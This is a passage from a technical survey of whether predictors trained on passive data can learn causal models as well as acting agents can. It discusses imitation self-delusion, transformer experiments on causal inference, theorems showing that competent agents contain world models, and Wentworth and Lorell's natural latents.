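The expert in the five-variable task knows no more about a new graph than the learner does, and everything the expert finds out is in the record. People who write real text often act on information they don't write down. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that imitating an expert who does this can fail no matter how many demonstrations the learner has.

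Ortega and colleagues' simplest example resembles Johnston and colleagues' machine with two arms. One of two boxes contains a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A predictor given only the expert's choices and their results correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. But if the predictor then chooses a box itself, by sampling from its predictions of the expert's choice, it assigns probability one to finding the prize in whichever box it picks, when the true probability is one half. It has treated its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, which would be reasonable only if the expert had made the choice. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

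The mistake can persist even when the predictor observes the results of its actions. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the expert plays a machine, the odds that it is the best, rather than any other given machine, rise by a factor of 6. If the machine then fails to pay, those odds fall by a factor of 3. So a predictor that treats its own choices like the expert's doubles the odds on a machine that has just failed to pay. This predictor settled on the wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each. A version that treated its own choices as interventions, and so learned only from the payouts, found the best machine every time.

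The two versions differ in whether the learner calculates with P(· | a) or P(· | do(a)). Computing P(· | do(a)) requires a causal model that includes the influence of the expert's knowledge on the choice. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method that avoids the problem, in which the learner acts and the expert then reveals what they would have done. This requires an expert during training, and in 2021 they considered the problem open for a learner with only recorded demonstrations. A dataset could contain every possible sequence of actions and results and still reflect the expert's hidden knowledge, so they stress that the problem isn't caused by a lack of data.

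In a conversation, a language model that has written that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers may treat its own sentence as evidence about the menu, as if an informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the text reveals what the author knew, and large when it doesn't. Text often includes the author's reasons, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations can supply some of the missing knowledge. Training in which a model acts and sees the consequences, such as reinforcement learning after pretraining, may also help.

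### What text leaves out

Hidden knowledge also affects how much of pretraining text is interventional. Most routine decisions respond to circumstances. If a shop raises its prices whenever demand is high, the records of its price rises are observational, because nobody has altered its usual way of setting prices. Such records are still useful to somebody who will act as people have acted before, the situation covered by Johnston and colleagues' idea of precedent. But the records that work like the data in the theorems come from trials, tinkering and debugging, in which somebody changes something for reasons unrelated to its usual causes.

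Text often indicates whether it records an intervention or an observation. "We gave half the patients the drug" labels the event as an intervention. Recordings of other people's actions often lack such a label, as when a video doesn't record which buttons were pressed. Text can be ambiguous too, since "Patients on the drug lived longer" could come from a trial or from ordinary hospital records. Data without labels can still be useful. Lampinen and colleagues cite a method by Faria and colleagues that infers causal relations from data in which the interventions aren't marked.

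Selective reporting is harder to deal with, because the missing records may have been the informative ones. Suppose 1,000 people take a useless cold remedy, and half of them feel better within three days. All 500 of them write about it online, but only 100 of the others do. A reader then finds 500 successes in 600 reports, or 83%, although every report is true and describes a real intervention. More text of the same kind would not correct the figure. An agent that gave the remedy to 1,000 people itself would see all the results and find a rate of 50%. This advantage of acting doesn't depend on the theorems, although a spectator with the full records would have it too. People also write about selective reporting, so a capable predictor might learn to allow for it.

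### Recitation

Even if text contains plenty of causal information, a predictor might only repeat it. Lampinen and colleagues quote this objection from Willig and colleagues, who call language models "causal parrots". On this view, a model learns correlations between causal facts and the sentences that describe them, and nobody should expect it to generalize to causal questions that the text doesn't answer. Pearl's remark about inoculations is a similar objection.

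The objection grants that predictors can learn particular causal facts, which is hard to deny for facts that people often write down. To find out whether they can do more, researchers need to ask questions whose answers are not in the training text. For most commercial language models, nobody outside the company can check whether an answer is in that text. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore use OLMo and BLOOM, two language models with public training text, to study how far correct causal answers depend on memorisation and how false causal statements in the text affect them.

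Researchers can also write the training text themselves. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) invented a small language that describes causal models with four variables, V1 to V4. Each variable equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the lower-numbered variables plus random noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Each model has a four-letter name.

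The training text contained two kinds of strings. Data strings give a model's name, up to two interventions, and one noisy sample of the variables under those interventions. Inference strings give a model's name, one or two observed values, up to two interventions, and the correct answer to a counterfactual question, which is the mean and standard deviation each variable would have had. Butkus and Kriegeskorte left out all the inference strings for 1,000 of the models, so a network could not memorise counterfactual answers about those models. It had to work them out from the noisy samples and from the way such questions work in other models.

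They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or number) in this text. The next table compares the average error in the predicted means with the error from always guessing the overall average.

| Models | Network's error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| With data and inference strings | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| With data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

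The network was as accurate on the 1,000 held-out models as on the others. It could not have recited the answers, because they were not in the text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have discovered causal structures in the data strings and applied a general method of counterfactual inference to them.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal models inside the network. For each constant and weight, they trained a linear classifier to predict its value from the network's internal activity after the model's name. In the seventh of the network's twelve layers, the classifiers were right between 45% and 100% of the time, depending on the quantity, while guessing would be right a third of the time. They then altered the internal activity so that a classifier would predict 1 instead of 0 for one weight. In the example they show, the network's answers changed to those that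 are correct for the causal model with that weight changed. This is better evidence than the classifiers' accuracy alone, because it suggests that the network uses the information to compute its answers.

The experiment shows less about interventions than it may seem to. Causes always have lower numbers than their effects, and the noise terms are independent. Someone who knows this could recover every weight from observational data by ordinary regression of V2 on V1, then of V3 on V1 and V2, and so on. Once the network has learned this ordering from the text, it doesn't have to work out which way an arrow points, as it would in the problem of A and B. The text also marks every intervention with a special token and contains correct counterfactual answers for 58,049 other models, which makes it more like a textbook than ordinary prose. Butkus (2025) lists as an open question whether the findings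 extend to real language models and to more complex causal structures.

### Latent variables

The variables already had names or separate inputs in both Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network experiment and the five-variable task, so the learners did not have to discover them. Newer experiments come closer to testing whether predictors learn latent variables, though mostly under conditions where passive data could be enough to learn them.

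*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports on 45 two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences whose elements share hidden causes. The networks predicted well even at positions they had not been trained on in a particular context. Their predictions also respected the independences in the true causal graph, so that, given a common cause, its effects were uninformative about one another. The networks therefore seem to have learned the roles of the underlying variables. But these patterns of dependence are present in observational data, and an optimal predictor needs them to predict accurately. The result supports the claim that predictors find latent variables that produce such patterns, though it gives no reason to think they find variables that only an intervention could single out.

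The order of events can sometimes take the place of an intervention, because later events don't cause earlier ones. *Models with a Cause* proves that, given temporal order and standard causal assumptions, existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model of how tokens depend on earlier tokens. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, use trained next-token predictors to extract causal graphs from single sequences of events, such as a vehicle's fault codes. Relying on order works best when the tokens are the events of interest. In ordinary prose, a writer may mention a crash before the icy road that caused it, and a causal model of the tokens would describe what led to each word, not what led to the crash.

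*CausalNTP* (2026) shows how this can mislead a predictor. In its setting, each training sample lists some of the variables in a causal graph with noisy values, in causal order or some other order. A causal predictor would predict each variable only from its direct causes. Ordinary next-token training did not reliably produce one, and its predictions got worse when the order at test time differed from the training order, whichever order that was. The paper proposes a modified training objective, under which the simplest network that fits is provably a causal predictor. Ordinary training fails here because effects are also useful evidence. If the text has already mentioned wet pavements, for example, a good predictor should use them as evidence of rain. A predictor that uses effects in this way can still have a correct causal model, so the result only counts against the idea that prediction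 automatically isolates causes.

There is therefore good evidence that predictors acquire causal facts, and evidence from small controlled settings that they can acquire strategies for finding more. The evidence that they discover causal latent variables on their own is much weaker, but predictors trained on human text may not have to. People who can move one ball at a time write about "the red ball" and "the blue ball", and seldom about the midpoint between them. Their words already divide the world into things that people can change separately, and representing those things would help a language model learn to use the words. The model can thus acquire an agent's variables without acting, much as the networks in the game with coloured shapes acquired whichever feature the explanations mentioned.

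A predictor trained only on raw video or sensor readings cannot take causal abstractions from human text, and text does not supply variables that nobody has yet found or named. When a language model uses the same abstractions as the people who wrote its training text, both may have found those abstractions natural, but the model may instead have taken them from the text.

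## What an agent's competence implies about its causal model

The identifiability theorems start from a learner's data and establish which causal models those data allow. Some newer theorems start from the learner's performance instead, and show that if it does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, its choices determine a model of its environment, however it was trained. This matters because acting well might require a causal model that predicting well does not. If so, agents and predictors could learn different models from the same data.

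### Two treatments

The main result comes from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). In the paper's setup, a learner makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on variables in its environment, some of which it may be unable to observe. Someone then intervenes on the environment and tells the learner what the intervention was, and the learner must decide again without further training.

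One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. Suppose that treatment 1 cures patients who have an infection, treatment 2 cures those who don't, and the doctor can't test for infection. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that half of all patients in past records have inflammation, and that 80% of these have an infection, compared with 40% of the rest. The overall infection rate is therefore 60%, so treatment 1 is the better choice. The records fit two causal models, one in which inflammation makes infection more likely and one in which infection causes inflammation.

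In the new ward, every patient has taken a drug that prevents inflammation. If inflammation makes infection more likely, the infection rate falls to 40% and the doctor should switch to treatment 2. If infection causes inflammation, the rate is still 60% and treatment 1 remains better. A doctor with the wrong model cures 40% of the patients instead of 60%. A doctor who reliably chooses well in such wards must therefore have the causal direction right.

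An observer can also work out the infection rate p in the new ward from the doctor's choices. If the doctor chooses treatment 1, the observer describes a mixed ward, in which a fraction q of the patients have had only the drug against inflammation and the rest have also had any infection removed. The doctor can't tell which patients are which. The infection rate in the mixed ward is qp, so treatment 1 is better when qp is above ½. As the observer lowers q from 1, a doctor who chooses optimally switches to treatment 2 at q = 1/(2p). A switch at q = 5/6 means p is 0.6, so infection causes inflammation. If the doctor had first chosen treatment 2, the observer would have mixed in patients who all have an infection.

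The observer has to know what the doctor is trying to achieve. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model, because many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour. If the doctor cared twice as much about curing patients with an infection, treatment 1 would be better whenever qp was above ⅓. A switch at 5/6 would then mean that p is 0.4. An observer who saw only this ward and was wrong about the doctor's priorities would infer the wrong causal direction.

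### The general theorem

Richens and Everitt require the learner to handle all "local" interventions. These change a variable's value based only on that value, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a set amount or swapping yes and no. An intervention that made infection depend on inflammation would not be local, and it would create a loop if infection already caused inflammation. Local interventions make sense whichever way the causal arrows point, so describing them doesn't reveal the causal structure. The learner must handle them on any of the variables, in any random mixture, and also when some of its usual observations are hidden.

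Regret measures performance as the gap between the learner's expected payoff and the best possible one. If regret is zero after every such intervention, the learner's choices determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the payoff, directly or indirectly. The proof repeats the method of the mixed ward, using switch points to calculate one mechanism at a time. It starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly and works back through their causes.

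The theorem assumes that no single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment. If one were, the learner would have nothing to learn. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because a variable can affect the payoff without ever affecting which decision is best. For example, it might increase the variance of payoffs without changing their average.

When the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to it. Suppose the doctor's cure rate is always within two percentage points of the best possible. If p is 0.6, this doctor might switch treatments at any q between about 0.82 and 0.85, and the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.61. If inflammation changed the infection rate by only half a percentage point, the doctor's choices might not show it, so the recovered graph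 can lack weaker arrows. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, to see how the errors depend on regret.

They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose with low regret after an intervention. The theorem is a counterpart to the causal hierarchy theorem, since it shows that optimal choices under local interventions almost always determine the effects of interventions, which observational data almost never do.

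### Robustness without acting

Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not affect any environment variable that determines the payoff. For example, the doctor's choice of treatment affects who recovers, but not who had an infection in the first place. Classification and other prediction tasks satisfy this assumption. Most reinforcement learning tasks do not, because the learner's actions change the environment's state and its payoff depends on that state. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

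The theorem therefore does not require the learner to intervene on anything. One of the paper's examples is an ordinary supervised learner that predicts a label from some features after somebody has altered the process that generates them. The learner needs a causal model only because it must keep doing well when mechanisms change. The theorem would cover a pretrained predictor that met this requirement, but not an agent that acts competently in a single unchanging environment.

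This doesn't show that predictors can meet the demand. Richens and Everitt point out that a learner that adapts to such changes must have solved a hidden causal discovery problem. In the doctor example, the records alone aren't enough to solve it, so the learner would also need an assumption about the mechanisms or the report of a trial. Sometimes unlabeled data from the altered environment are enough. If somebody is known to have changed the distribution of the labels and the features change too, the labels must affect the features. A learner that can experiment in the altered environment, like the network that learned to experiment from an expert's records, could collect the missing data itself. In each case the learner needs the right information, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the learner produced it or received it.

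The demand is also very strong, since hardly any real learner has to cope with every intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect learners that are robust to fewer changes to have less complete causal models. For example, a robot that always works at a level table doesn't need to know what the table's slope affects. Acting may still push a learner towards robustness, because an agent that tries something new often changes the conditions for its next choice. But a predictor trained on text about many trials, accidents and repairs also has to make predictions about altered conditions.

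### Many goals in one environment

A second result removes the restriction on the decision but keeps the environment fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. This function stays the same over time, the agent always sees the current state, and it can reach every state from every other.

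The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as reaching the charger and then the door, and some goals offer a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer who knows the agent's policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

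√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method again uses bets. Suppose that when a robot nudges a ball, the ball drops into a groove with probability 0.7. The observer offers the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then get at most k drops in 100 nudges, or turn right and then get more than k drops in 100 nudges. An optimal robot turns right when k is 69 and left when k is 70, so the observer concludes that the probability is about 0.7.

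Longer goals reveal the probabilities more precisely. For a transition with probability ½ and an optimal agent, the maximum error is 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within 0.07 at depth 1,001. For rare transitions, though, an error that is small in absolute terms may still be larger than the probability itself.

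Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for all goals about the very next state, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability. For example, in an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal for an immediate goal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't reveal them.

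They also tested a version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about their models. The method still recovered the transition function with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents were passive learners, trained on records of random actions. They acquired accurate models of what actions do because the recorded actions served as the experiments they needed.

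### What transition probabilities leave open

A complete transition function may not determine every causal relationship in an environment. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two parts, X and Y, where X affects Y within a single time step. To plan perfectly, an agent needs only the joint probabilities of the next X and the next Y for each action. Almost all such probabilities are consistent both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to altered environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

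Suppose an agent has a button that draws new values of the quantities A and B from their joint distribution, rounded so that there are finitely many possible values. The agent can learn how often each pair of values comes up, and choose perfectly among goals that involve A and B, without knowing which causes the other. A second button that sets B to 5 would have different transition probabilities depending on whether A causes B or B causes A. But to infer the causal direction from these probabilities, the agent would have to know that the button changes only B, and the transition function doesn't contain that information.

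The transition function also doesn't determine which variables to use. A learner can describe two balls on a track by their positions, or by their midpoint and the distance between them. Each arrangement of the balls is one state in both descriptions, and the probabilities of moving from one arrangement to another are the same. An agent could therefore perform every task involving the balls perfectly using either pair of variables. The argument about convergence depends on this choice of variables, which competence in one environment doesn't determine.

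The theorem about robustness establishes more, but it determines only the arrows among variables that somebody has already chosen, because the interventions the learner must cope with are changes to those variables. Richens and Everitt present it as a theoretical justification for causal representation learning, the search for causal variables in raw data. However, it supports learning the arrows more strongly than it supports preferring one set of variables to another.

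### Randomised agents and hidden states

The result about goals assumes that the agent acts deterministically and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent randomises, the observer can still recover the transition probabilities, though less precisely than from a deterministic agent, as long as the agent achieves more than half of the best possible success rate. At or below half, the agent could choose between the two sides of every bet by flipping a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

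Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. The observer can ask it to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a robot aims for one drop of the ball rather than two misses in a row, the probability P of a drop must be at least (1 − P)², so P is above 0.38. The observer can narrow the range for P by varying the lengths of the runs.

The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if all states look identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve them without ever finding out that it has. The agent needs its knowledge only for its first choice, when it places its bet. After that it can move at random until it has made enough attempts, since there is no time limit. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where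 everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations. Each test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as a light coming on after the agent turns left twice. The agent bets on whether the result will occur, and the environment then carries out the actions. The agent's regret only has to be low on average over a distribution of tests, so the agent may do badly on some of them.

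Simple yes-or-no bets reveal little, because an agent bets "yes" whether the light has a 60% or a 90% chance of coming on. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the light and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lottery has a 75% chance, a good agent chooses the lottery when the light's chance is 60% and the light when it is 90%. If an agent always chooses correctly among ten evenly spaced lotteries, the observer can estimate the chances with a typical error of at most 5 percentage points.

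Nayebi also proves that an agent with low regret must remember what distinguishes two situations that look the same if they call for opposite, confident bets. Suppose two corridors look the same, but turning left leads to a charger 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the corridors must place the same bet in both, so it does badly in at least one.

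This leads to a convergence theorem. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and neither remembers any distinctions that the tests don't require, then each agent's memory is a function of the other's. The conclusion can fail if the agents have different tasks, which may need different distinctions, or if they remember more than their tasks require, as real learners often do. It is also weaker than the uniqueness in the identifiability theorems, because it guarantees only that the agents tell the same situations apart. One agent could still use the positions of two balls and the other their midpoint and distance.

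When the agent sees the whole state, Nayebi recovers transition probabilities much as Richens and colleagues do, but from agents that may randomise and need low regret only on average. These probabilities describe the effects of interventions only if choosing an action is at least approximately the same as intervening. They don't determine how variables that change in the same time step are related, and they generally aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions. In the tests with hidden states, the bets don't affect the environment, so a predictor that answers questions about the results of possible actions could also satisfy the conditions.

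### Recoverable models and represented ones

These theorems all concern what an observer can calculate from a learner's choices, which may differ from what the learner represents. An observer could calculate the tilt of the Earth's axis from a table of sunrise times for every date and latitude, but no entry in the table represents the tilt, and someone could compile the table by observation without having heard of the tilt. Similarly, the doctor might have memorised the best treatment for each kind of ward. Levine makes this point about the theorem on robustness, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show how an agent uses its model or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

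The objection is hard to dismiss, though memorisation becomes less plausible as the range of tasks grows. There are infinitely many possible mixed wards, so no doctor can memorise an answer for each. A learner with finite memory needs a rule that covers them all. A causal model is one compact way to get such a rule, but there may be others. For example, a learner could store the switch points without representing the infection rate.

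A learner may also represent something much simpler than a full model of its environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give the example of a hidden bit and an agent with two actions, one that resets the bit at random and one that leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading. Predicting the readings for every possible sequence of actions requires infinitely many states, because a long run without resets can lead to any of infinitely many degrees of confidence about the bit. But if the agent always resets after one or two steps, a finite number of states is enough to predict its actions and readings. A learner trained on records of this agent might therefore learn the smaller model, which does not predict what would happen if the agent stopped resetting.

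Researchers have to look inside a learner to find out what it represents. Butkus and Kriegeskorte did this with probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data. That network learned passively, so a learner doesn't need to act to represent the state of a game.

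When a probe finds a model in a network, it may be unclear whether the network already contained that model or training the probe introduced it. Recovering a model from behaviour avoids this problem, but Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss knowledge that an agent has but does not use, for instance because it plans badly. The proof by Richens and Everitt also assumes that the observer can ask unlimited questions and get exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many questions the observer would need if it saw only samples of the agent's choices.

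Levine also asks whose variables the recovered model uses. In these theorems, the variables are the observer's, because the observer chooses how to describe the interventions and goals. Two robust learners could therefore yield the same causal model when questioned in the same terms, even if each used its own variables.

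## Natural latents and uniqueness without intervention

The argument's fourth premise is that claims of convergence concern features on which the models that fit the observations differ. This could be false however many models fit. If they all contain some of the same information, two predictors will both have it whichever models they settle on, and so will an agent whose experiments rule out most of the models. Wentworth and Lorell prove theorems about when learners must have information in common, none of which involves an intervention.

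### Two agents who make the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose observations divide into parts X₁ and X₂. In one of their examples, the parts are chunks of gas, some distance from each other in a container at thermal equilibrium. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of states of the two chunks, an assumption called agreement on observables. They may explain these probabilities with different latent variables, but each agent's latent Λ has to make the parts independent:

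P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent that does this is a mediator. Temperature is at least approximately a mediator. If you don't know the temperature, fast molecules in one chunk are a sign of fast molecules in the other. Once you know it, observing the molecules in one chunk gives you almost no more information about those in the other, because many collisions have scrambled any further connection between them.

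A latent is redundant if each part of a system alone is enough to work it out. Temperature is approximately redundant if the parts are large enough, because it is proportional to the molecules' average energy of motion, which can be estimated from a large sample. A cube of air a tenth of a millimetre across contains about 25 trillion molecules, and their speeds would give the temperature to within about one part in six million. An estimate from ten molecules would typically be off by about 26%.

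Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A full list of the positions and speeds of the molecules in X₁ is a mediator, because once Alice has the list, X₂ can't help her predict anything more about X₁. But the list isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from X₂. Whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C is redundant, since either chunk would reveal it unless the temperature were extremely close to 20 °C. It isn't a mediator, because the chunks also have the same exact temperature, and knowing that both are hotter than 20 °C doesn't account for that match. A natural latent meets both conditions, as temperature approximately does.

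### Why every mediator contains the natural latent

The main theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant latent Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell explain that the mediator must carry all the information the two parts share, which includes any redundant latent.

When both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. Fixing Λ at one value makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Alice can work out Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. Two dice rolled separately, for example, will eventually show different numbers unless every face of both has the same number. So Λ′ cannot vary while Λ is fixed, which means Λ determines Λ′.

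In the gas example, any mediator Bob uses as his latent must therefore determine the temperature, as the list of molecules in X₁ does. The natural latent is thus the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines all the others, such as whether the gas is hotter than 20 °C. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

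The theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most of the flips in each batch were heads. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, but the majority result is only approximately redundant, because the batches can disagree when the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

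### What the guarantee requires

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator, and any mediator Bob might use determines it. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ alone, since each is a mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. Since it is both a mediator and redundant, it is natural.

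The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule in X₁, Alice's latent, the temperature, is a function of what he tracks, but she cannot work out his latent from hers. Bob also doesn't need a concept of temperature, just as someone can memorise a city's street map without having a concept of its average street length. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument, not a theorem, for expecting minds to represent natural latents separately. A system with limited capacity that predicts some observations from others has an incentive to store the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any one input has an incentive to rely on redundant information.

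The larger limitation is that a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists if and only if each part determines some common quantity and the parts are independent given that quantity. The quantities A and B from the start of the discussion have no exact natural latent. Their joint distribution is Gaussian and every combination of values is possible, so the only quantities that A and B each determine are constants. Conditioning on a constant leaves A and B correlated. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect two learners to share a latent in the case that introduced the problem of causal direction.

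Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate, and whether a variable qualifies then depends heavily on how one divides the observations. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about the die's bias, so the bias is not redundant across individual rolls. But the first 500 rolls and the next 500 would give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which makes it a good natural latent between the two halves. In another of their examples, a system with fast and slow changes, whatever stays the same over a long period while everything else gets scrambled is approximately a natural latent between the system's earlier and later states.

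### A weaker kind of uniqueness

Natural latents require neither interventions nor a restricted mixing function, but they are unique in a weaker sense than the latents in the identifiability theorems. Suppose two cameras each photograph the whole track and the two balls on it, with independent errors. The arrangement of the balls is a natural latent between the photographs, because each photograph reveals it and they have nothing else in common. The balls' positions determine their midpoint and distance, and vice versa, so both descriptions are the same natural latent. A learner can therefore rewrite all the variables together in any reversible way, not just rescale each one separately, and still have the same natural latent.

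Different photographs could separate the balls, as pushing one ball at a time does. If two of them showed only the first ball, its position would be the natural latent between those two. This resembles the questionnaire with separate questions for each trait, but someone first has to find the right photographs.

The gas has the same ambiguity if its density is also unknown. Each chunk then reveals both temperature and density, and the natural latent is that pair. The pair of temperature and pressure is equally a natural latent, because an ideal gas's pressure is proportional to density times temperature. Heating the gas in a sealed, rigid container raises its temperature and pressure but leaves its density unchanged, which gives an experimenter a reason to prefer temperature and density. If the container has a piston that moves freely, heating raises the temperature and lowers the density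 but leaves the pressure unchanged, so the experimenter has a reason to prefer temperature and pressure. Someone who only watches has the same information as these experimenters but neither of their reasons for preferring one pair.

Even that shared information may be hard to use. If Alice stores a number and Bob stores an encrypted version of it, each latent determines the other in principle, but Alice couldn't translate Bob's latent in a reasonable time without the key. The theorems describe what information the latents share but ignore how much computation it takes to translate between them, so they don't show that two learners' concepts will be easy to match.

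The fourth premise is therefore true when the learners are supposed to converge on arrows or on a choice among equivalent sets of variables, but false when they are supposed to converge on natural latents. Every model that fits the observations and explains the connection between the parts has to contain those latents.

### Two lights

Learners can share a natural latent and still disagree about what an action would do, as a minimal example shows (it does not come from Wentworth and Lorell). Two lights are both on half the time and both off the other half. Their shared state is an exact natural latent because either light reveals it and, once it is fixed, neither light can vary, so the lights are independent given that state.

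Alice thinks a hidden switch controls both lights. Bob thinks the right light has a sensor that copies the left one. They make the same predictions about the lights as long as nobody interferes, and their latents carry the same single bit. But if somebody disconnects the left light and turns it on by hand, Alice expects the right light to be on half the time, as before, and Bob expects it to be on.

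Suppose Alice is right, and an agent sets the left light at random half the time and otherwise leaves it alone. The lights always match when the agent leaves the left light alone and match half the time when the agent sets it, so over all the data they match with probability 0.75. The uncertainty about the right light, given the left one, is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits. The table compares this with the case where Bob is right.

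| Data | Hidden switch: lights match | Uncertainty about the right light | Right copies left: lights match | Uncertainty about the right light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | Always | 0 bits | Always | 0 bits |
| Agent sets the left light at random | Half the time | 1 bit | Always | 0 bits |
| Both, pooled in equal amounts | 75% of the time | 0.81 bits | Always | 0 bits |

With a hidden switch, the pooled data have no exact natural latent. The state of the switch is still a mediator, but it is no longer redundant, because it can't be reliably inferred from the left light. All four combinations of the lights now occur, so the only redundant quantities are constants, and a constant cannot explain why the lights match more often than not. The agent's actions have therefore removed an abstraction that a passive learner would find immediately. If the right light instead copies the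 left one, the same actions leave the natural latent intact.

### Recording the regime

A natural latent exists again if the agent records its interventions. Suppose each light's record includes a note of whether the agent set the left light. Either record alone is then enough to determine a new latent, which consists of the note and, when the agent did not intervene, the lights' shared state. The two records are independent given this latent, so it is an exact natural latent of the data from both regimes. When the agent does not intervene, the new latent carries the same information as the passive learner's latent.

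Both records have to show whether the agent acted. If the only sign is a hand next to the left light, someone who sees only the right light cannot tell whether the agent acted, and again no exact natural latent exists. The hand still helps, because with it the left-hand record leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the switch instead of 0.81.

Some latents are approximately natural both in pooled data and in each of the distributions pooled, even without any such note. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for this. Suppose someone pools data from several distributions and computes a latent from the data by the same rule throughout. If the latent is approximately natural over the pool, and slightly changing the proportions doesn't affect how well it meets the two conditions, then it is approximately natural in each distribution. The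 redundancy part of the proof shows that the error in the pool is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate distributions. For the two lights, if the latent is the state of the right light, the left light leaves 0 bits of uncertainty about it in one regime and 1 bit in the other. The average is 0.5 bits, which is below the pooled figure of 0.81.

This theorem matters for convergence because the passive learner's data can be one of the distributions in the agent's pool. If the agent finds a latent that meets the theorem's conditions, that latent is also natural in the passive learner's data. Any natural latent that the passive learner finds between the same parts must then carry the same information as the agent's. The result is approximate, and it weakens if the agent rarely observes without intervening. When only 1% of the pool is passive data, the error on that data could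 be 100 times the error on the whole pool.

Pooling can make an agent lose a natural latent. It can also produce one that a passive learner lacks, but it shouldn't produce one that conflicts with the passive learner's. Suppose the hidden switch is normally always on. A passive learner sees two lights that never change, and has no use for a latent that connects them. The switch is a constant in its data, and so trivially natural. An agent that flips the switch sees both lights go out together, and the state of the switch becomes a natural latent in its data. This fits the weaker form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and a spectator who watched the agent flip the switch would acquire the abstraction too.

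### Agents who do not quite agree

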